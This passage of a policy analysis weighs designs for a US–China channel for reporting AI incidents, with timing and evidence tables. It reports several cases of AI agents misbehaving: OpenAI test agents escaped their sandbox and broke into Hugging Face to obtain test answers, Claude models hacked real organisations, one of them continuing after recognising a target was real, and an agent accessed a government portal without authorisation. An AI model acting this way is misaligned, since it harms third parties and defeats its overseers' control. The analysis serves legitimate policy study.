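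| Trigger | An accident or unexpected behaviour, and possibly planned training runs | Left to the dialogue to agree | A sudden event that needs an urgent, large-scale response |
| Routine use | A shared habit of using hotlines | Regular meetings | Regular exchanges outside emergencies |
| Obligations | Could include a duty to notify | Agreed notification procedures | None that either side could enforce |
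| Model | The 1963 Hotline and the 1971 accidents agreement | The MMCA | The NRRCs |

The designs would handle the same event differently. If American naval drones stopped obeying their operators and headed towards a Chinese warship, Ruhl's hotline would cover the case, and Godek and Elmgren's design would send the warning through a defence channel. The civilian office proposed by Elmgren and Koh would first have to get the facts from the Pentagon, and the event might not meet their definition, which covers events that require a large-scale response.

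The proposed office would be better suited to handling the theft of an AI model. If criminals stole a powerful model from a Chinese company and used it to attack hospitals in both countries, technical staff could exchange details that a president or general would not understand. American officials might at first suspect the Chinese government, but the proposed rules would still allow an alert because nobody would yet have attributed the attack to a state. However, Chinese officials might hesitate to send information that American officials could later use to accuse them.

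A high threshold would also leave the channel idle most of the time. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*. The incident would probably not qualify under the definition in the provisional recommendations, since it hardly required a large-scale emergency response. Elmgren and Koh therefore want regular exchanges outside emergencies to keep the staff in practice. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, also argue that the two governments need "a habit of talking" before an AI crisis.

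The channel Bessent has described is closer to a notification channel than to a presidential hotline. The two governments also announced it together with a dialogue, and Elmgren and Koh had suggested placing such a channel inside or next to a dialogue. There is no public evidence that the negotiators took the idea from them.

### Objections and replies

The most obvious objection is that Beijing may not answer. Ruhl acknowledges that China has ignored crisis lines before, but sees this as a stronger reason to build a shared culture of using them. To support that argument, he would have to explain how another line would create the habit when at least six earlier channels did not.

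Routine messages are the best answer so far, and the NRRCs kept exchanging them after Russia invaded Ukraine. But treaties required most of those messages. A voluntary AI channel would have no required messages, so its staff would have routine messages to exchange only if both governments kept finding something worth sending.

Beijing might also demand concessions in return for taking part. Elmgren and Koh reply that neither side can use the channel as leverage if both fear AI incidents about equally, and they think the two governments' fears are converging. In the United States, the limited release of Anthropic's model Mythos seems to have made the Trump administration take the risks of advanced AI more seriously, and an executive order on oversight followed. In China, the national emergency plan of 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, and Xi has warned of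 "technological loss of control". This is reasonable evidence that both governments want protection from AI accidents in general. But in a particular incident, one side may want answers while the other wants to hide an embarrassing failure.

Elmgren and Koh hope that civilian agencies will be less exposed to political disputes than armed forces. August 2022 offers little support for this, because Beijing suspended cooperation on climate change, drugs and cross-border crime along with the military talks. The AI talks have since continued through one smaller dispute. The presidents discussed AI three days after the US Commerce Department moved on 16 November to tighten restrictions on China's access to advanced chips.

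Critics in the US Congress have long argued that technical exchanges with China help its armed forces. In 2023 some House Republicans urged the State Department to let a 1979 agreement on scientific cooperation expire for that reason. The Biden administration renewed the agreement in December 2024, but limited it to basic research and excluded emerging technologies such as AI. Supporters of an incident channel reply that it would be much narrower. Elmgren and Koh would restrict it to facts about incidents, and MacCarthy and Schonander would keep export controls, open-source policy and Chinese access to American models out of the wider dialogue.

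The narrow scope addresses only part of the objection. An alert that a model has escaped its operators' control is more useful if it describes what the model can do and which weakness it exploited. But those details could also help a rival build a similar model or attack systems that still have the weakness. Officials could protect their secrets by sending a vaguer warning, but it would be less useful and harder to believe.

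Both governments have also suspected that talk of AI safety is a trick. Trump called existential fears about AI a "sick conspiracy" to help China win, while the Chinese leadership and media accused Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of "fearmongering" to help the United States, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*. When Trump agreed to the channel in September, he still said he was reluctant to add guardrails that might cause the United States to lose its lead.

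Bessent argues that warnings and competition can coexist. After Shenzhen, he said that the agreement on human involvement in military decisions had "nothing to do with competition". In the same interview, he said American companies must stay ahead to defend against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. A channel that only carries alerts fits that view because it slows neither side down.

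Senator Bernie Sanders wants more than a channel. He appeared at the Capitol with scientists from both countries and called for international cooperation to keep humanity from losing control of AI. Responsible Statecraft's *Sanders urges cooperation with China to avert AI apocalypse* contrasts his position with the prevailing mood in Washington. MacCarthy and Schonander advise against seeking an arms-control treaty for AI and favour a modest exchange of technical practices. An incident channel would be a small step on either view, since neither government would have to change how it builds or uses AI.

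A more practical objection is that each government may know too little about incidents in its own country. Elmgren and Koh accept that domestic reporting is underdeveloped in both countries and that this could cause misperception. They still advise starting now, because a channel will take time to negotiate and AI is advancing quickly. That is sensible if the governments improve domestic reporting at the same time. Otherwise, an American duty officer might truthfully tell Beijing that Washington had no record of an incident, when the company responsible had not reported it.

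## Where AI incidents differ from the earlier cases

In most of the earlier incidents, a person had done something that a government could investigate and explain, such as a pilot straying off course or officers breaking procedure and firing a missile. An AI incident may begin with software that nobody is directing, inside a company whose staff have not noticed. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, treats the planned US–China channel, which has no means of enforcement or verification, as a confidence-building measure. She thinks the Cold War record can help assess its prospects, but that AI also brings new problems.

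### A swarm that loses contact

Ruhl's example of an American drone that loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea shows how little time there might be. Suppose instead that a swarm of aerial drones loses its link to the American ship that launched it. The drones are 20 nautical miles from a Chinese destroyer and flying towards it at 60 knots, or one nautical mile a minute. The destroyer's captain will open fire if they come within five nautical miles, which they will do in 15 minutes. All the times below are assumptions.

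| Step | Embassy (minutes) | Direct line (minutes) | Direct line, pre-authorised notice (minutes) | Signal at the scene (minutes) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Detecting | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Authorising | 45 | 45 | 0 | 0 |
| Drafting | 20 | 20 | 1 | 0 |
| Transmitting | 60 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Translating | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Interpreting | 20 | 20 | 4 | 1 |
| Deciding | 15 | 15 | 15 | 2 |
| **Total** | **174** | **115** | **25** | **5** |

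A direct line between the capitals cuts transmission time by 59 minutes, but the message still arrives 100 minutes too late. A pre-authorised notice, like the missile-launch notices that the NRRCs send, saves another 90 minutes. A duty officer would enter the time, place and number of drones in an agreed form, without asking a superior or drafting any text. Even this misses the deadline, because Beijing has to decide what to do and get an order to its ship. Only a signal at the scene, from the drones or the ship that launched them, reaches the captain in time.

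The captain has to know what the signal means, so the two navies would need to agree on it beforehand. They could also agree on how a drone must behave when it loses contact, for instance by turning away from any foreign ship. Ruhl notes that an American government commission on AI suggested an "International Autonomous Incidents Agreement" modelled on INCSEA. The old dispute over fixed minimum distances might be easier to settle for drones than for captains, because a distance is far easier to program than "caution and prudence". However, the fault that cut the link might also stop the drone from obeying the rule. A separate beacon, or a radio call from the launching ship, would be more dependable.

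The direct line could still affect what happens next. Suppose the captain shoots down several drones, and Beijing will decide two hours after the swarm lost contact whether to attack the ship that launched it. An explanation sent over the direct line would arrive five minutes before that decision, and one sent through the embassy would arrive almost an hour after it.

The assumed 45 minutes for authorisation would probably be too short if the swarm were Chinese. Carla Freeman, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, argues that the top leadership's decision on a response "may take days if not longer" (quoted in Baptista and Chen, 2026, *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*). The existing defence telephone link is no quicker, since a call requires 48 hours' notice, according to Elmgren and Koh. Pre-authorised notices would therefore save the most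 time on the Chinese side, but China's leaders would have to let a duty officer admit a fault before they had approved an account of it.

### When machines respond to machines

The drones in this example merely fly on, but the danger grows when automated systems on both sides react to each other. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, whose proposals Baptista and Chen describe, worries about defensive AI that responds automatically to suspicious network activity. The other side could mistake the response for an attack and retaliate before anyone understood what had happened. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a similar hypothetical spiral between drone fleets that guard a border under rigid rules, where each violation triggers a response that goes further across the border. Escalation of this kind does not require an AI system to decide to start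 a war, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out.

These cases are imagined, and no government has reported a military one. But AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, have already acted too quickly for an official to authorise a message about each action. In July 2026 a group of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The company's investigators reconstructed about 17,600 separate actions over five days, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. On the busiest day the agents took 7,677 actions, or one every 11 seconds on average.

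*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) compares runaway escalation between autonomous weapons to a market crash, but weapons could kill people before anyone intervened. After American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes in May 2010, regulators introduced automatic pauses in the trading of individual shares to give people time to examine what was happening. Rival armed forces could each build similar pauses into their own systems, though no regulator can impose them on both sides.

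Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, similarly argues that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or vital infrastructure. This rule would slow the attack to the speed of a human decision, which may be more practical than speeding up messages to match the machines. Jiang adds that the two governments need a shared definition of "meaningful human control", or they could use the term for very different degrees of automation. Neither government has publicly endorsed these proposals.

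### When the operator does not know

In September 2026 CNN reported that American forces had come close to boarding a Chinese ship in the Middle East earlier that year. American intelligence had indicated that the ship was carrying components related to nuclear weapons. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that officials called off the operation after finding that a chatbot used by an analyst had misidentified the cargo. Geo News' *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (2026) adds that they discovered the error only shortly before the operation was due. The account rests on four anonymous sources, one of whom said the false report "almost started a war".

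If the boarding had gone ahead and Beijing had telephoned to ask why, an American officer would have replied in good faith that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons, and a faster line would only have delivered that mistake sooner. In theory, crisis channels help because each government knows the truth about its own actions and only has to pass it on. That assumption was already doubtful in 1962, when Khrushchev blamed Cubans for a missile that Soviet troops had fired. It is even more doubtful when neither the operator nor the analyst can see why an AI system produced a particular result.

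The Americans in the swarm example would face the same difficulty. Suppose they think a technical fault is 60 per cent likely, jamming 25 per cent and a hack 15 per cent. If they immediately tell Beijing that a fault is to blame, they have a 40 per cent chance of being wrong. A later correction might look like a lie, much as India's changing explanation of its stray missile in 2022 gave Pakistan a reason for doubt.

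They could instead report only what they know, which is that they have lost contact, did not order this course and are trying to regain control. Jiang's proposed hotline would let a government describe an operation as accidental, unauthorised or "still under investigation". ATOM 666, one of the coded messages of 1976, similarly reported an unexplained nuclear incident. But a deceiver could send such a message just as easily, and would never have to defend the details.

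Even a full investigation can leave the cause of an incident open to argument. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which the company told its Claude models to break into fictional computer systems and said that they had no internet access. A configuration error had given them access, and they broke into the systems of three real organisations. In a sense the models did as instructed, though against the wrong targets. But one of them continued after recognising that a target was real, while another stopped. Anthropic concluded that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. An official classifying the incidents might reasonably have recorded both that the models malfunctioned and that they followed instructions.

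### Evidence that could be shared

AI systems usually leave detailed records, so in principle a government could back its explanation with plenty of evidence. But the same records can reveal how a weapon works or which weaknesses a model can exploit.

| Evidence | What the rival could check it against | What it would expose |
|---|---|---|
| Drones' positions and the time they lost contact | Its own radar tracks | Very little |
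| Recall orders that the operators sent | Its own recordings of radio traffic | Frequencies and some command procedures |
| Passwords and server names from a cyber incident | Its own network records | A few details of the sender's network |
| Complete logs of the system's actions | Only the actions that touched its own systems | Tactics, capabilities and unrepaired weaknesses |
| The AI model itself | Tests of how it behaves | Almost everything the sender wants to protect |

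The items that are easiest to share are also among the easiest to check, because the rival already holds matching evidence, as Moscow did when Johnson denied in 1967 that US carriers had launched attacks. Complete logs are less persuasive than they look, because a government that had planned an attack could prepare false ones, and the rival could verify only the parts it had seen for itself.

The attack on Hugging Face shows that a few matching details can be enough to connect two investigations without an exchange of complete records. OpenAI, whose agents turned out to be responsible, found some Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had left behind. According to OpenAI, Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the attack, and that the name of an OpenAI server appeared in its investigation. The two companies had no reason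 to deceive each other, but rival governments might suspect that someone had planted the matching details.

A government could also make later changes to its records detectable. It could immediately send the rival a cryptographic hash of its logs, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. The logs would stay secret, but if the government later disclosed them, the rival could confirm that they were the same ones. The hash would not reveal whether someone had falsified the logs before the incident.

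Companies have brought in outsiders to help prove what happened in an incident while keeping sensitive details secret. Anthropic promised to publish a lightly redacted transcript of one incident and was negotiating to give METR, an independent evaluation organisation, access to all the transcripts. OpenAI brought in METR, another research group and a security company (OpenAI, 2026). The United States and China have no outside body that both would trust with military records, and in 2022 India would not accept even a joint investigation with Pakistan.

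Elmgren and Koh would keep attribution and intelligence exchange off their proposed channel. That should make it easier for the two governments to agree to it, but technical facts and attribution may be hard to separate. In the Hugging Face case, a few technical facts revealed who was responsible.

### Companies, open models and third parties

OpenAI had been testing how well its models could break into computer systems. It meant to keep them off the internet, but they found a way to access it and attacked Hugging Face to get the answers to the test.

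| 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and OpenAI's staff let the test continue |
| 5 July | After another alert, OpenAI takes a compromised internal system offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber tests |
| 8 July | The agents reach the public internet |
| 11–13 July | The agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
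| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face, as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | OpenAI receives a further alert |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and informs Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI informs the public |

OpenAI made its public statement 13 days after its agents escaped onto the internet. For the first 12 of those days, it did not know that they had attacked Hugging Face. On 17 July it still thought it might be one of the victims. If the agents had broken into a Chinese power company, and Beijing had asked Washington about it that day, American officials might well have checked with OpenAI and passed on a sincere but false denial.

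OpenAI had earlier chances to find out, as its technical report acknowledges and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) stresses. Anthropic took longer to find its incidents, which dated back to April. It discovered them on 23 and 24 July, when OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to search its records. It notified the three organisations on 27 July, and the two it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

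A company that knows about an incident may not have to tell its government. California, New York and Illinois define reportable incidents identically, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). Three of the four categories require actual harm, such as injury or death. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and the attack on Hugging Face arguably did not qualify. Mission Local reported that California's government said the attack fell below the state's threshold. According to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026), Congress has passed no law on what counts as an AI incident or how to report one, whereas the European Union requires the makers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents.

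OpenAI disclosed the attack anyway. President Trump's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, was briefed on the disclosure, according to an article republished by the office of Rep. Ted Lieu, a Democrat. Nobody has said publicly whether the White House knew earlier. Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement by 16 July, so some officials may have heard about it from the victim before OpenAI knew it was responsible.

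Finding the right official could take more time. Baptista and Chen report that the arms-control department of China's foreign ministry is responsible for AI, while in Washington the National Security Council, the State Department, the Pentagon and other agencies share that responsibility. Requiring companies to alert one named office within a few hours would shorten the total delay far more than a better link to Beijing would.

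Open models, which anyone can download and run, are a harder problem because there may be no company to report an incident. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) states that the company did not know whether the attacker was using an open model or one that a company hosts. Hugging Face analysed the attack with GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, after commercial models refused to process the attack code. An American company thus defended itself with a Chinese model, so a model's origin is weak evidence of who is using it. If criminals in a third country attacked both nations with such a model, neither government would have an accident to explain, and they could use a channel only to compare findings.

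### Forged messages

On 28 November 2008, while gunmen were still attacking Mumbai, Pakistan's president took a threatening phone call from someone claiming to be India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee. Pakistan put its air force on high alert. Mukherjee later said he had made no such call. Impersonating an official now takes less skill because of AI. In June 2025, someone used AI to imitate the voice and writing style of the American secretary of state, Marco Rubio, and contacted three foreign ministers through a messaging app. The attempt failed, but copying a voice has since become easier.

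The possibility of forgery also makes honest messages less convincing. In the worked example of the stray missile, documentary evidence cut the estimated chance of a deliberate strike from 0.4 to 0.07. If a forger had an even chance of supplying an identical message and documents, whether or not the strike was deliberate, the same evidence would cut the estimate only to 0.27. A line that lets the receiver confirm who sent the message would bring the estimate back to 0.07. This benefit does not depend on speed, and it may be the best new argument for a dedicated channel.

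Existing lines between presidents and defence ministries offer some protection against forged messages, since a forger would have to get into the equipment at one end. Technical staff at civilian agencies mostly have ordinary telephones and e-mail, which are easier to imitate, so they would gain more from a new channel. Text sent over dedicated equipment would also be safer than a call in which officials rely on recognising each other's voices.

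An authenticated line confirms where a message came from, but the official sending it may still be lying or may believe a forged report. A line is more useful against forgeries that circulate in public. If a fake video showed a Chinese general announcing an attack, Beijing could disown it over the line within minutes. A government planning a real attack would also call the video fake, so Washington would still have to check what Chinese forces were doing.

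### Slow incidents, risk-taking and deception

One argument against a fast channel is that most AI incidents will leave enough time for ordinary diplomacy. Arnold and Llerena think only a small subset of the most severe incidents will need a rapid response, and that many, including the attack on Hugging Face, "may allow for more relaxed reporting timelines". The known cases from 2026 support this view. The agents acted every few seconds, but the people involved took days or months to work out what had happened, and delaying a message between capitals by a few hours would have made no difference.

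But the victims in these cases were companies and other organisations that could not retaliate. A government under attack starts deciding how to respond when it notices the damage, however long the other side takes to investigate. Military systems could also leave much less time to respond, as the swarm example shows. The slow cases are therefore a good reason to improve reporting by companies first, but a weaker reason to do without an urgent channel.

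The seat-belt argument against military hotlines could also apply to AI. A navy might deploy poorly tested drones more readily if it expected to be able to explain an accident over the hotline. No study has measured this effect for AI. The effect is probably small while each side doubts the other would answer, and it would grow if both sides came to trust the channel.

Deception is the more serious objection, because a government that had ordered a cyberattack could now claim that an experimental AI system had escaped its control. That would have sounded far-fetched before 2026, but OpenAI and Anthropic have since shown that such escapes happen. Each real accident makes the next false claim more plausible. The excuse would become less believable if one government used it often, but using it once at the start of a war might be enough.

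The two governments could reduce both risk-taking and deception by agreeing that a government that reports an accident must stop using the system involved until it finds the cause. OpenAI did something similar when it stopped all training and use of its unreleased model on 25 July. Grounding every drone of the same type would hamper a navy, and in busy waters a rival could observe it fairly easily. The rule would give commanders a reason to test their drones properly, and a government that had attacked on purpose would be reluctant to give up the weapon it was using. The rule might also tempt a government to hide a real accident, so it would work best for incidents that the other side was likely to notice anyway.
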